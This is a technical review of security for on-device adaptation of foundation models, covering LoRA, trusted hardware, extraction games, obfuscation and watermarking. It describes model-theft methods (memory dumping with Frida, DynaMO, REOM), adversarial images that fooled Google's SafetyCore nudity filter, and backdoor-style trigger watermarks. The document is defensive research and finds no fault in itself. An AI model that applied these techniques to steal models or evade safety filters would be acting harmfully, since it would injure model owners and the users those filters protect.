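# Defences for on-device adaptation of foundation models, and how to test them

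## What is adapted on a device, and who might attack it

A foundation model is a large model that its maker trains on broad data and developers then adapt to many tasks. Most people use these models through services that run in data centres, but smaller ones now run on phones, laptops and embedded boards. On-device adaptation means using the user's own hardware to change how a model behaves, either by loading a small add-on or by training on the device, once or continually. For example, a phone could train its model on years of stored messages to draft replies in its owner's style, without any of those messages leaving the phone.

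This creates security problems for two parties with different interests. The company that built the model has distributed it to millions of people, some of whom may copy or alter it. The device's owner has let private data shape a set of numbers that other software or a company's server may be able to read. Defences for on-device adaptation are methods meant to prevent these harms, such as encryption, isolated hardware and limits on what a training update reveals.

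### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. A layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a grid of numbers W and passes on the result, y = Wx. W is a weight matrix, and its entries are called weights, or parameters. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on narrower data. The software runs an example through the model, measures the error, and works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient for each weight, which is how the error would change if that weight moved a little. An optimiser then adjusts the weights, using running values kept from earlier steps. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) counts three extra values for every trained parameter, one gradient and two optimiser values. Fine-tuning all of a model with billions of parameters therefore takes several times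 as much memory as running it, which is more than a phone has available.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way around this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W and trained only a small correction to it:

y = Wx + BAx

If W is a d by k matrix, B is d by r and A is r by k, where r, the rank, is small. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model's behaviour is initially unchanged. For a 768 by 768 layer, W holds 589,824 weights. At rank 8, B and A hold 6,144 each, or 12,288 together, about 2 per cent of the original. The saving grows with the size of the model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two of the matrices in each layer and cut the saved file for a task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

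B and A together make up an adapter, and the frozen parameters are the base weights. Since BA has the same shape as W, a developer can keep the adapter in a separate file and swap it for another, or merge it into W in advance so that it adds no time when the model runs. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA from the merged matrix restores W. Similarly, anyone who has both the merged matrix and the original W can subtract W to recover BA, so merging does not hide the adapter from them.

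### Three forms of adaptation

In the simplest form of on-device adaptation, a vendor or app developer trains an adapter on its own computers and ships it to the device. The device loads only the finished matrices and receives none of the training data, except whatever the adapter has memorised.

Training on the device itself, with the owner's data, is harder, and Geyko and colleagues give the fullest account of what it takes. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 17 Pro, storing the base weights at 4 bits each and training rank-8 adapters on two matrices in each of the model's 36 blocks. The task was to use a person's earlier reviews to predict how they would rate a product. Training on 405 reviews used about half a battery charge, and training on 987 emptied a full battery before it finished. The phone heated up within minutes and slowed to about half its initial speed.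 iOS also cut off access to the GPU within seconds of the app leaving the foreground, so the screen had to stay on for hours. Even so, the adapters improved personalisation as much as adapters trained on a server.

Their design splits the learning into two stages. The first trains a task adapter on many people's data and merges it into the base model, and the second trains a per-user adapter on top. The server can do the first stage, and only the second needs the phone. This matters for security because one device can then hold a company's trained product and one person's private history in the same set of layers.

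In federated learning, each device updates a model locally and sends the resulting parameters to a server, which combines them into a shared model and sends that back to every device (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*). With LoRA, these messages can be very small because devices can share only the adapters. Rondanini, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-based Parameter-Efficient LLMs for Continuous Learning in Edge-based Malware Detection*, used a method closely related to federated learning to train small language models to detect malicious network traffic. A coordinator merged and redistributed only the adapters, which were 0.6 to 1.8 MB. In simulated rounds on two public datasets, sharing adapters raised accuracy by up to 20 to 25 per cent over isolated training when a device encountered attacks from the other dataset. The raw traffic stayed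 on the devices, but this does not fully protect it, since an attacker can use the gradients and activations that leave a device to reconstruct the data behind them, as Geyko and colleagues note.

### What vendors ship and permit

Android's built-in model is Gemini Nano. Apps reach it through a system service, AICore, and all share one copy of the base model, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. Google trains the adapters. It tests each feature, such as summarising or proofreading, and then decides whether that feature needs its own LoRA adapter (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025, *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs*). The overview describes prompting, agents and ready-made features for developers, but lists no way to load their own adapter into Gemini Nano or to train it. Developers who want that control can bring a separate fine-tuned model to Android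 through the LiteRT-LM tool (Shi, 2026, *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences*).

Apple used to let outside developers adapt its built-in model but no longer does. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a developer trained a LoRA adapter on a Mac or Linux machine, got special permission from Apple to deploy it, and shipped it as a file of about 160 MB. Each new version of the system model required a new adapter. The last release of the training toolkit does not work with iOS 27 or Apple's other 2026 operating systems, and a reply in the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that support has ended. Developers can still use other models, local or remote, through the same programming framework, according to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*.

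Microsoft is the most permissive of the three. Its Phi Silica model runs on recent Windows PCs, using a chip for AI arithmetic called the neural processing unit (NPU). Microsoft's *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica* describes how developers train an adapter in Microsoft's cloud, download it, and load it on the PC through an experimental interface that takes the path of an ordinary file. Training typically takes 45 to 60 minutes. On the same page, Microsoft warns that a poorly tuned model may repeat its training data word for word, and makes the developer responsible for removing personal information first.

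All of this adaptation uses adapters trained elsewhere, but general-purpose toolkits do allow training on the device. Apple's *Core ML* lets an app retrain or fine-tune a model with a person's data, and Google's *On-Device Training with LiteRT* shows how to do it on Android. Google's worked example, however, is a classifier for 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, with roughly 100,000 parameters. The model on Geyko and colleagues' iPhone was about 30,000 times larger. Geyko and colleagues state that the models deployed on phones today do not learn from their users' data, and the vendors' documentation gives no reason to doubt this. Current phones can train foundation models locally, but their makers have not yet enabled it.

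### What there is to protect, and from whom

The base weights are the maker's main asset because they are expensive to train. An adapter is far smaller, but it may be worth as much to whoever trained it because it holds a company's expertise or a person's habits. Private training data is an asset of the device's owner, and so are the gradients and optimiser values that training leaves in memory, because they are derived from that data. The model's behaviour matters to everyone. It should answer as its maker or owner intended, and it should still refuse dangerous requests after adaptation.

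On-device adaptation faces four kinds of attacker. The device owner has physical access to the machine, can install any software on it and has unlimited time. Malware or a compromised operating system works against the owner from inside the device. A server that coordinates training has access to whatever the devices send it. A supplier of training data or ready-made adapters can put something harmful into them before they reach the device.

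| Who needs protection | What is at stake | From whom | A typical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Base weights, shipped adapter | Device owner | Copying the model out of storage or memory |
| Device owner | Private data, gradients, personal adapter | Malware or a compromised operating system | Reading memory during training |
| Device owner | Private data | Server | Reconstructing records from updates |
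| Device owner | The model's behaviour | Supplier of data or adapters | Planting a hidden trigger |
| Other users of a shared model | The model's behaviour | Owner of one participating device | Sending a corrupted update |

The device owner is the attacker in the first and last rows and the victim in the middle three. A claim that a model is "secure on the device" therefore means little unless it is clear which row it refers to. For example, file encryption that unlocks with the owner's passcode protects a personal adapter from a thief but doesn't protect the maker's weights from the owner.

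How realistic an attack is also depends on the row. In *SoK*, a systematisation of research on mobile AI security, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sort attackers by whether they can reach the model's inputs, the stored model or the running program. They judge that attacks on the stored model are often the most practical, because anyone who installs the app receives the file. *Amulet* (2025), a paper on protected inference, notes that models are often stored on devices unencrypted. Watching a running program is easy on a phone that the attacker owns and has prepared for the purpose, but much harder on somebody else's phone, and results from the first situation do not carry over to the second.

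### Protected hardware

Normally the operating system, and anyone who takes control of it, can read the memory of every app. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the device that the hardware isolates so that the main operating system can't read or change the code and data inside. Most research on phones uses Arm's TEE design, TrustZone. Everything outside the TEE is called the normal world, which includes the main operating system and usually the GPU or NPU.

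A TEE can keep data secret from the device's owner, which ordinary software cannot do for long. But *Amulet* describes the memory inside a TEE as too small for models with many parameters, and the fast chips are generally outside it. Huang and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: the whole model in the normal world, the whole model in isolation, or a split that protects only some layers or weights. TZ-LLM, one of the systems in their catalogue, isolates a whole language model with TrustZone.

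A company can use attestation to check remotely that its model is going into a real TEE and not into a program that imitates one. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, about which code or model is running. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) lists TrustZone, Intel SGX and Apple's Secure Enclave among the hardware that can anchor such statements. In Offline Model Guard, a 2020 system that Huang and colleagues describe, the protected area must pass this check before it receives the encrypted model and decrypts it inside. Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is free of mistakes.

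### What security research has covered

Huang and colleagues (July 2026) conclude that research on mobile AI security has dealt only with read-only models, which run but do not learn, and that the security of on-device training remains unexplored. They point out that training exposes gradients, parameter updates and user data while it runs. Their own catalogue of defences supports the first conclusion, since every class in it, from obfuscation to watermarking, addresses theft of a finished model and none is aimed at the by-products of training.

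"Unexplored" is still too strong. Federated training has its own security literature, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise several surveys of it, including one from 2021 that covers both leaks from updates and poisoned data. There are also a few schemes for fine-tuning a model whose weights stay hidden, and Geyko and colleagues cite PAE MobiLLM (2025), a method for privacy-aware fine-tuning on mobile devices. Huang and colleagues also call the security of language models on phones unexplored, although their catalogue lists several systems built to protect such models. It would be fairer to say that very few people have tried to attack a foundation model that trains on a single device from its owner's data.

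A second review, by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, examined 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 but excluded training from the start, so the absence of training from its results doesn't settle the matter either. The papers it covers lean towards the first row of the table, with about a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defences concerning theft of intellectual property.

An attacker can also train or tamper with a model stored in the read-only format, even if its maker never meant it to be adaptable. Huang and colleagues describe REOM, a tool that converts inference-only models back into versions that support gradients, and TYPHON, an attack that rebuilds a writable copy and changes selected weights.

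Training gives a defender more to protect than running a model does. Running a model only sends data forward through W, but training with LoRA also sends gradients back through the frozen W at every step. Geyko and colleagues found that this backward pass took up most of the time. A scheme that hides W during the forward pass must also hide it during the backward pass, and must protect the gradients, the optimiser values and the changing adapter. Tests that only run the model don't check any of these additional protections.

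## What it means for a model on a device to be protected

A model on somebody else's phone needs both confidentiality and integrity. Huang and colleagues define confidentiality as protection against disclosure or extraction of the model, and integrity as protection against changing or replacing it. Both must cover every form the model takes on the device, including the stored file and the decrypted copy in memory. Confidentiality is hard to define exactly, because a different set of weights that does the same job may be worth just as much to a thief.

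### The extraction game

Cryptographers often define security as a game, with rules for what an attacker may see and do and a condition for winning. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets up such a game for models on devices. A company fine-tunes a public model on private data and installs the resulting "victim model" on the attacker's device. A TEE does the light work and leaves the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary chip. The chip receives only masked weights, which the TEE has transformed so that the chip can compute with them without access to the originals. The attacker follows the protocol and cannot break into the TEE, but records everything outside it.

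Two budgets limit the attacker. T is the number of differently masked versions of the weights that the attacker may record, since some schemes change their masks from time to time. B is the number of labelled examples the attacker has for the task, which in Zhou and colleagues' experiments is at most 1 per cent of the original training set. The attacker also knows the public model and how the masking scheme works, but not its secret keys. The attacker then builds a copy, called the surrogate model, and wins if

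accuracy(surrogate) ≥ accuracy(victim) − δ

on the same test set. Zhou and colleagues set δ to 0.05, so a copy within five percentage points of the victim counts as stolen.

The definition covers every practical attack within the budgets, including those not yet invented, whereas an experiment can only try particular attacks. One successful attack is therefore enough to break a scheme, but a failed attack is evidence only about that attack. The margin also has to be smaller than the accuracy gained from private fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had raised accuracy by only four points, an attacker could win this game by submitting the public model unchanged.

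### Two references and a ratio

An attack's score is hard to interpret without two reference scores. The white-box reference is the attacker's score when the weights are fully exposed. The black-box reference is the score when the attacker learns nothing from the protected weights and has only public models and limited task data. Zhou and colleagues obtain the black-box reference by fine-tuning the public model on the attacker's 1 per cent of the data, and the white-box reference by giving the victim model the same extra training. They then divide the surrogate's accuracy by the black-box reference. A ratio of 1 means that this particular attack gained no measurable benefit from the masked weights.

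Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) had already used both references in *No Privacy Left Outside*, with a stricter black box that returns only the predicted label and no confidence score. All 24 popular Android apps they checked showed users only the label. They treated this black box as the best protection that any split between a TEE and a GPU could achieve, and did not try to stop leaks through the labels.

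In one example, Zhou and colleagues masked BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters, using ArrowCloak, one of several masking schemes they tested. The task was MNLI, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| What the attacker starts from | Accuracy | Ratio to black-box |
|---|---|---|
| The exposed victim (white-box reference) | 84.67% | 1.85 |
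| The public model (black-box reference) | 45.80% | 1.00 |
| Masked weights, used as they are | 32.03% | 0.70 |
| Masked weights, after the Collapse attack | 83.59% | 1.83 |

There are three possible answers, so guessing gets about 33 per cent. The attacker who used the masked weights as they were did no better, and the other masking schemes gave similar figures, between 32 and 35 per cent. These scores show only that masked weights are a bad place to start training, not that the model is well protected. Zhou and colleagues point out that the masked weights are worse than the public model. A sensible attacker would start from the public model instead and get 45.80 per cent, or find a way to undo the mask, as Zhou and colleagues' own attack, Collapse, did. If the white-box score stands for the victim's accuracy, the attacker needed 79.67 per cent to win and got 83.59 with Collapse.

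A ratio below 1 is therefore a sign of a poor attack, yet researchers present such ratios as extra protection. In *MirageNet*, Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) report a ratio of 0.56 for their masking scheme for image models and describe it as a 44 per cent drop from the black-box level. They concede that highly adaptive attackers may still approach that level, but any attacker with the same data can reach it by ignoring the masked weights. Zhou and colleagues make a similar mistake with a defence of their own, which they say performs "even better" where the ratio falls to 0.78. They do state that they did not adapt their attack to the new defence, and claim no general security for it.

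The ratio also has a different ceiling for each task. On MNLI with a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the black-box reference is 72.36 per cent and the white-box reference is 91.41 per cent. A ratio of 1.2 would then mean an accuracy of about 87 per cent, which is within five points of the victim's and so counts as theft. For BERT-Base, the same ratio would mean an accuracy of 55 per cent, which is far too low to count as theft.

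### Four goals for a thief

"Stealing a model" can refer to at least four different goals.

| Goal | The attacker succeeds if the copy |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | has the same parameters as the victim |
| Same outputs (agreement) | gives the victim's answers, including the wrong ones |
| Same task accuracy | is right about as often on the victim's task |
| General capability | can do the many other things that the base model can do |

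*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the first three and explains why nobody can recover exact weights from outputs alone. In a common type of network, doubling all the weights that lead into a neuron, along with its bias, and halving those that lead out of it leaves every output unchanged. So does shuffling the order of the neurons. Many sets of weights therefore behave identically, and queries can at best identify the whole group. An attacker who reads the weights from memory gets the exact values.

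Agreement measures how often a copy gives the same answer as the victim, whereas task accuracy measures how often it gives the true label (*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, 2024). The two goals conflict wherever the victim is wrong. A competitor who wants a working product cares about accuracy, while someone preparing a further attack cares more about agreement, because inputs that fool a faithful copy are more likely to fool the victim too. Agreement is harder to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for pictures of clothing and gave the attacker the victim's own training set. The copies agreed with the victim on 93.4 per cent of test pictures, but on only about 60 per cent of random noise images. Reusing the victim's random seeds raised agreement on the test pictures only to 93.7 per cent.

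Their list, which they drew up for single-task classifiers, omits general capability. This may be the most valuable thing to steal from a foundation model, and accuracy on one fine-tuned task does not measure it.

A defence can succeed against one of these goals and fail against another. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers made by adding LoRA adapters to a public vision model. In one experiment, they built a near-perfect copy by training a different base model on the victim's own data. The copy's predictions were closer to the victim's on the task it had learnt, such as recognising bird species, than on unrelated images from the web. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to the different base models. A defence that hid the base model well enough to force attackers to build copies like this one would do well in a test of agreement on arbitrary images,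 but it would fail to protect the bird classifier, which is what the company sells.

The opposite failure could harm a model maker more. A scheme that hides a secret adapter but leaves a secret base model readable could pass a test on the adapter's task while exposing everything else the base can do. Zhang and colleagues' own defence, TEESlice, also hides only small, privately trained parts and leaves its base exposed, but that base was already public.

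### The black-box reference moves with the attacker

The black-box reference depends on the attacker's data and training method. Jagielski and colleagues show how much this matters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With 250 queries to a victim that was 95.75 per cent accurate, ordinary training produced a copy with 53 per cent accuracy. MixMatch, which also learns from images that the attacker never sent to the victim, reached 88 per cent with the same number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues generously assumed that the attacker had all the victim's training images, though none of their labels.

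In Zhang and colleagues' study, the black-box references for three image models on CIFAR-10 were between 15 and 24 per cent, with a budget of fewer than 500 queries, under 1 per cent of the training data. Their attacker saw only labels and had no such pool of images, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, references this low leave a lot of room for a better attacker who never touches the protected weights. One of their exposed models, a ResNet18, scored 95.91 per cent against a reference of 19.88, a ratio of 4.8, which would fall to 1.09 if the reference were 88 per cent.

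Averages from different papers are also hard to compare. A completely unprotected model has an average ratio of 4.28 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 2.60 in Zheng and colleagues' and 1.46 in Zhou and colleagues'. All three groups exposed the whole model, so the differences come from the models, the tasks and the strength of the black-box attacker. Zheng and colleagues, for example, let the attacker use up to 10 per cent of the training data.

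A reference can also be too low because a training run went badly. On SST-2, a sentiment task with two possible answers, Zhou and colleagues report a black-box reference of 51.17 per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is about chance, even though the attacker had roughly 670 labelled examples. With the same amount of data, their attack on their new defence reached 66.94 per cent, or 1.31 times the reference. The masked weights may have leaked something useful, or the reference run may have failed. It is impossible to tell which, because they ran each setting in the main comparison only once.

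### What a black box still gives away

Even if a TEE hides every weight, the model must still return outputs to its user, and an attacker can train a copy on them. Wang and colleagues' attack needs little more than the names of the categories that the victim model recognises. A language model turns each name into varied descriptions, and an image generator turns the descriptions into pictures. The attacker runs the victim model on these pictures and trains a new LoRA adapter on its outputs. A version that uses fewer queries submits only pictures for which the copy's prediction is uncertain or differs from the intended category.

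With 10,000 queries and the same public base as the victim, the best copies reached 82.61 per cent on indoor scenes, where the victim scored 85.52, and 93.74 per cent on flowers, where it scored 98.66. Both are within five points of the victim, so even a perfect black box would lose on two of the five tasks by Zhou and colleagues' winning condition, although the query budget here is much larger than theirs. Copies built on a different base did not meet that condition on any task. Returning only labels, without confidence scores, helped only a little. On bird species, for example, it lowered the copy's accuracy from 75 to 67 per cent.

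Wang and colleagues also tried a defence in which the victim switches at random between two adapters trained to give different predictions. It cut an older attack's score on the bird task from 71 to 21 per cent, but the economical version of their own attack lost only about ten points.

The most direct evidence for language models on devices comes from *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether quantisation makes a model harder to copy. Quantisation rounds a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits so that it fits on small devices. The attacker sends the quantised model up to 1,000 instructions and sees only the text of its replies. To avoid wasting queries, the paper's method, CLIQ, sorts a pool of ordinary instructions into 100 groups by meaning and has a large language model write about ten new ones for each group. The attacker then trains a smaller student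 model on the replies, a process called distillation.

The victim was Qwen2.5-7B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B. Ding and colleagues scored them with BERT-F1, which compares the meaning of the words in two texts.

| Model | BERT-F1 |
|---|---|
| Student before the attack | 81.40 |
| Student after ordinary instructions | 83.75 |
| Student after CLIQ instructions | 84.35 |
| Victim, at 4 bits | 84.22 |

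The student ended up level with the victim, but it started less than three points behind. The scores must measure closeness to some other reference answers, because the victim would score 100 if they measured agreement with its own replies. They don't show whether the student learnt to reason or gained any of the victim's other abilities. The benefit of CLIQ is also unclear. Ding and colleagues' main comparison gives 77.97 for ordinary instructions, which is worse than the untrained student, but their fuller results give 83.75. If the second figure is right, choosing the queries carefully added only 0.6 points.

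The study does support the narrower conclusion that quantisation is not a defence. Rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits lowered its score by only about a quarter of a point, and student models still learnt from its replies. Ding and colleagues state that their method does not recover parameters or exact output distributions.

The stated reason for the limit of 1,000 queries is that each answer takes time and energy on a small device. Time and energy are weak limits on the device's owner, who can leave the phone plugged in for weeks. A cloud service can count queries and cut a customer off, but on a phone the counter would have to run inside protected hardware, or the owner could reset it.

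### Public and secret base models

In Zhou and colleagues' game, the base model is public, so the only secret is the difference between its weights and the victim model's. With LoRA, that difference is the product BA, so only the small adapter needs protecting. The defence doesn't need to protect general capability, because the attacker can get that by downloading the base model.

This suits a developer who fine-tunes an open model, but not a vendor that ships an unpublished base model. Attackers would have to start from a different, public model, which should lower the black-box reference. Wang and colleagues' results suggest by how much. The version of their attack that uses fewer resources reached 73 per cent on bird species with the victim's own base model and 50 per cent with a different one. A test on one task would also miss the theft of the unpublished model's general capability.

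### A user who can train the model

On-device training gives the user access to gradients as well as the model's answers. Jagielski and colleagues note that attacks generally become more effective as the victim model returns more information, from a label alone to the raw scores behind it. They also describe earlier work by Milli and colleagues, who showed in theory that an attacker could recover a working equivalent of a small network if each query also returned a gradient.

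LoRA training produces gradients as a matter of course. Take a layer y = Wx + BAx with W hidden, and let g be the gradient of the error with respect to y. For a single input vector x, the adapter's gradients are

gradient for B = g(Ax)ᵀ

gradient for A = (Bᵀg)xᵀ

Every column of the first matrix is a multiple of g, and every row of the second is a multiple of x. A user who can read these gradients therefore learns the layer's input x and the error signal g that comes back to it, each up to an unknown scale. An ordinary query reveals neither. B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is also zero at first, but x becomes visible once B has changed. Training on a long text adds many such products together, which makes the individual vectors harder to recover, but a user who chooses the training text can keep it very short. With values like these from neighbouring layers, an attacker could try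 to copy the model one block at a time, which should be easier than copying all of it from its final answers.

Zhou and colleagues' game does not include training. To cover it, the game would need a third budget, for training steps and any gradients or updated adapters the user receives from them. The black-box attacker would need the same access. Otherwise, the comparison would count the release of information that any usable training interface has to reveal as a failure of the defence.

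## Software protection and ownership marks

Software defences can make a model harder to steal, and the main attacker they face is the phone's owner. A developer can encrypt the model file, disguise the model's structure, compile it into the app's own code, or make it work only with a key tied to the app. These methods need no special hardware, so they work on almost any phone.

### Where an encrypted model becomes readable

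Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41 per cent) shipped their models without encryption, so anyone could copy them by unpacking the app. Encryption was much rarer in a later sample. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, found 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones in 403 apps from Google Play, although they searched for standard file names and may have missed encrypted models with unusual names.

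An app must decrypt an encrypted model into memory before using it, because the inference engine, the library that runs the model, accepts only its own unencrypted format.

| Stage | Form of the model | Where an attacker can copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage or download | Encrypted | Nowhere, without the key |
| Decryption | Plain, in a new block of memory | As the decryption function finishes |
| Loading | Plain, in the engine's format | At the call that loads the model |
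| Inference | Plain weights in memory | In a dump of the app's memory |
| Clean-up | Usually still plain | At the call that frees the memory |

Keeping the key in secure hardware would stop an attacker from copying the key, but the app would still receive the decrypted model.

Sun and colleagues attacked these stages with Frida, a widely used tool that inserts code into running apps. By default they copied large blocks of memory just before the app freed them, which captured 12 of the 15 models they describe individually. They selected 82 models and triggered 29. Some of the others were in banking or loan apps that required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted 18 of the 29, or 62 per cent, though the paper prints 66. Because many developers buy the same commercial models, those 18 affected 347 apps. One loan app encrypted each model, packed them into an archive and encrypted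 that too, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory.

Some on-device models are stored without encryption. SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024, checks images for nudity, and Google Messages blurs the ones it flags. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), who work for the company Skyld AI, describe finding the model among the service's downloaded files on a Pixel 6. It was an ordinary TensorFlow Lite file, the most common format for models in Android apps, which they recognised by the characters "TFL3" near the start.

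The model's weights were 8-bit integers. Each integer q stands for a real weight of about s(q − z), and the file also contains the scale s and the zero point z. Guyomard and colleagues used the conversion tool REOM to recover the weights and build a version that supports gradients. They then calculated small changes to the pixels of harmless pictures that made the model classify them as explicit, and Google Messages blurred all three of their examples. The same method could hide explicit images from the filter, but they chose not to illustrate this, and they give no success rate for either attack. They also point out that encryption would not have stopped them, because most inference engines are open source and an attacker with full control of the phone can easily find the function that loads the model and intercept the model there.

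### Disguising the structure

Disguises are meant to make a model hard to understand even for someone who has the file. This matters because many app models are adapted from public ones. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) compared the layers of app models with those of public models to find which public model each app model came from. They then used those public models to design images that fooled the models in 38 of 53 apps.

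*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) combines five ways to disguise a model. It gives every layer a random name, moves the weights out of the model file into the library that runs the model, falsifies the listed shapes of the layers' outputs, and adds false connections and false layers. A layer that computes y = σ(Wx + b), where b is a list of constants and σ is a simple non-linear function, appears in the file only as y = g(x), with a meaningless name for g. A rebuilt library does the real calculation and ignores the false parts. On ten models, the outputs didn't change. Running time rose by about 1 per cent and memory use by about 20 per cent, and the apps grew by 3.2 to 59.8 MB.

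The disguise fails once the app is running. The library looks up the code for each layer by name, so an attacker can find the right function from a random name as easily as from the real one. In *DynaMO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped design ModelObfuscator, built an attack that exploits this weakness. It finds each layer's function and inserts code where the function loads its weights, to save them. To identify false layers, it makes one layer at a time pass its input through unchanged and checks whether the output changes. The attack recovered 98.76 per cent of the weights and told real layers from false ones with 99.89 per cent accuracy, taking between 5 and 20 minutes per model.

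DynaMO itself is the defence they propose in response. It multiplies the weights of one layer by a random factor a and divides those of a later layer by the same factor. For two layers without constants, this gives

(W₂/a)(aW₁x) = W₂W₁x

The output is correct, but neither W₁ nor W₂ ever appears in memory in its original form. The same scheme can include the false layers, so removing one now changes the output. Huang and colleagues report in *SoK* that DynaMO cuts weight extraction from 98.76 to 52.52 per cent and uses 28.1 per cent more memory.

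These numbers overstate the protection. Zhou and colleagues count weights as extracted only if they match the originals to within 0.0001, so rescaled weights count as a failure for the attacker. Yet the rescaled layers still give the right answers together, so a thief who copies all of them, including the false layers, has a model that works as well as the original. Multiplying a whole layer by one number also leaves the ratios between its weights unchanged. DynaMO therefore makes the exact weights harder to obtain but does little to stop a thief from getting the model's accuracy or general capability.

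DynaMO would also complicate on-device adaptation. An adapter trained for weights W adds BAx to the layer's output, but if the layer uses aW, the adapter has to add aBAx. The developer would have to rescale each adapter, and anyone who compared the original and rescaled versions could work out the scaling factor a.

### Native code and app-bound keys

CustomDLCoder replaces the model file with a C++ program that does the same calculation. According to *Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024), it builds this program from the TensorFlow Lite code that the particular model needs. The paper reports no overhead on 11 models, including GPT-2. An attacker who searches the app won't find a model file, but the program still has to contain or load the model's parameters. Sun and colleagues also note that a thief can reuse a disguised model whole without understanding it. Compiled models can sometimes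 be recovered, too. Huang and colleagues' *SoK* describes REDLC, a tool that analyses programs produced by another model compiler, TVM, and regenerates models that an attacker can retrain.

Another approach is to make a model useless outside its own app. Commercial vendors in Sun and colleagues' survey required the app to present a licence file before the model would decrypt. But developers shipped the licence unprotected inside the app, and the survey found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence.

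MMGuard, which *SoK* also describes, ties the model to the app more closely. It stores some layers' weights in an altered form and derives a key from information about the app and its owner's signature. Without the right key, the weights don't unpack correctly and the model gives poor predictions. At start-up, the app also computes a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and stops if the hash is wrong. MMGuard worked on 37 of 43 apps, and the failures were mostly cases where it did not support the model or its operations. It lengthened start-up by 50 to 69 per cent, or 449 milliseconds on average. As Huang and colleagues point out, the main weakness is that the app generates the key, checks the hash and unpacks the weights on the attacker's own device, where the attacker can watch or rewrite the code.

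A hash check also conflicts with local training, since any update to the model changes its hash. With LoRA, a developer could check only the frozen base weights, but then the check would not detect tampering with the adapter.

### What software cannot hide

All these defences face the same objection. To give correct answers, the device must combine the user's input with the model's weights or an equivalent set of numbers. An attacker who controls the operating system can pause the program, read whatever it is using, and eventually recover at least a working equivalent of the model.

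The argument assumes that the attacker can read all the memory involved, which protected hardware is designed to prevent. Cryptographic methods that compute directly on encrypted data also avoid this assumption, but *DynaMO* describes them as too demanding for models on phones.

Software protection can still make recovering a model slower and harder. Sun and colleagues' method worked on only 7 of the 21 encrypted models in the *THEMIS* study. Huang and colleagues raised this to 19 by also tracing the app's function calls to recover missing information about the models' inputs and outputs. *THEMIS* attributes the two remaining failures to unfamiliar decryption functions, so unusual decryption code can still hinder a general-purpose tool.

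Whether the extra work deters anyone depends on what the model is worth. Sun and colleagues allowed two hours per app, while one vendor charged 50,000 to 200,000 dollars a year for a licence to use its models offline. The work also gets easier with repetition, because one person can write a tool that many others use. Delay helps most when a vendor replaces its model often and changes the protection each time.

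### Marking a model to prove ownership

A watermark can help an owner prove theft afterwards, but it does not prevent it. Some watermarks are patterns in the weights, so the owner needs access to the suspect model's file to check them. Others are unusual behaviours that the owner deliberately trains into the model, using the same mechanism as a backdoor for a different purpose. For example, an owner could train an image classifier to output "keep left" for any traffic sign that has a small square in one corner. The owner keeps this trigger secret and tests a suspect app by showing it images that contain the square.

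THEMIS adds marks of this second kind to finished apps. An app store would run it, so developers would need no expertise. The tool extracts the model from the app, rebuilds it in a form that allows changes, edits its last layer and reassembles the app. Suppose X holds the inputs to that layer for a batch of trigger images, one row per image. The layer's scores for each possible answer are

S = XW + b

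THEMIS swaps two scores in each row so that the preset answer comes out highest. It then calculates new weights from the altered scores S′:

W′ = X⁺(S′ − b)

X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, which gives the best fit when no exact solution exists. The method needs no gradients, so it works on models that cannot be trained.

The results depend on how much suitable data the app store has. If the app doesn't list the model's categories, THEMIS has to make training images from unrelated pictures. Huang and colleagues tested three models on four image datasets.

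| Data available for marking | Trigger images that gave the preset answer | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No category labels | 80.1–89.6% | 12.76 points |
| Labels and 10% of the data | 86.6–95.0% | 6.68 points |
| Labels and all the data | 92.6–98.8% | 0.87 points |

A suspect model is treated as stolen if it gives the preset answer for at least 40 per cent of trigger images, a threshold chosen by comparing 100 marked models with 100 clean ones. A loss of nearly 13 points would be unacceptable in most products, so in practice this kind of marking needs data similar to the developer's own.

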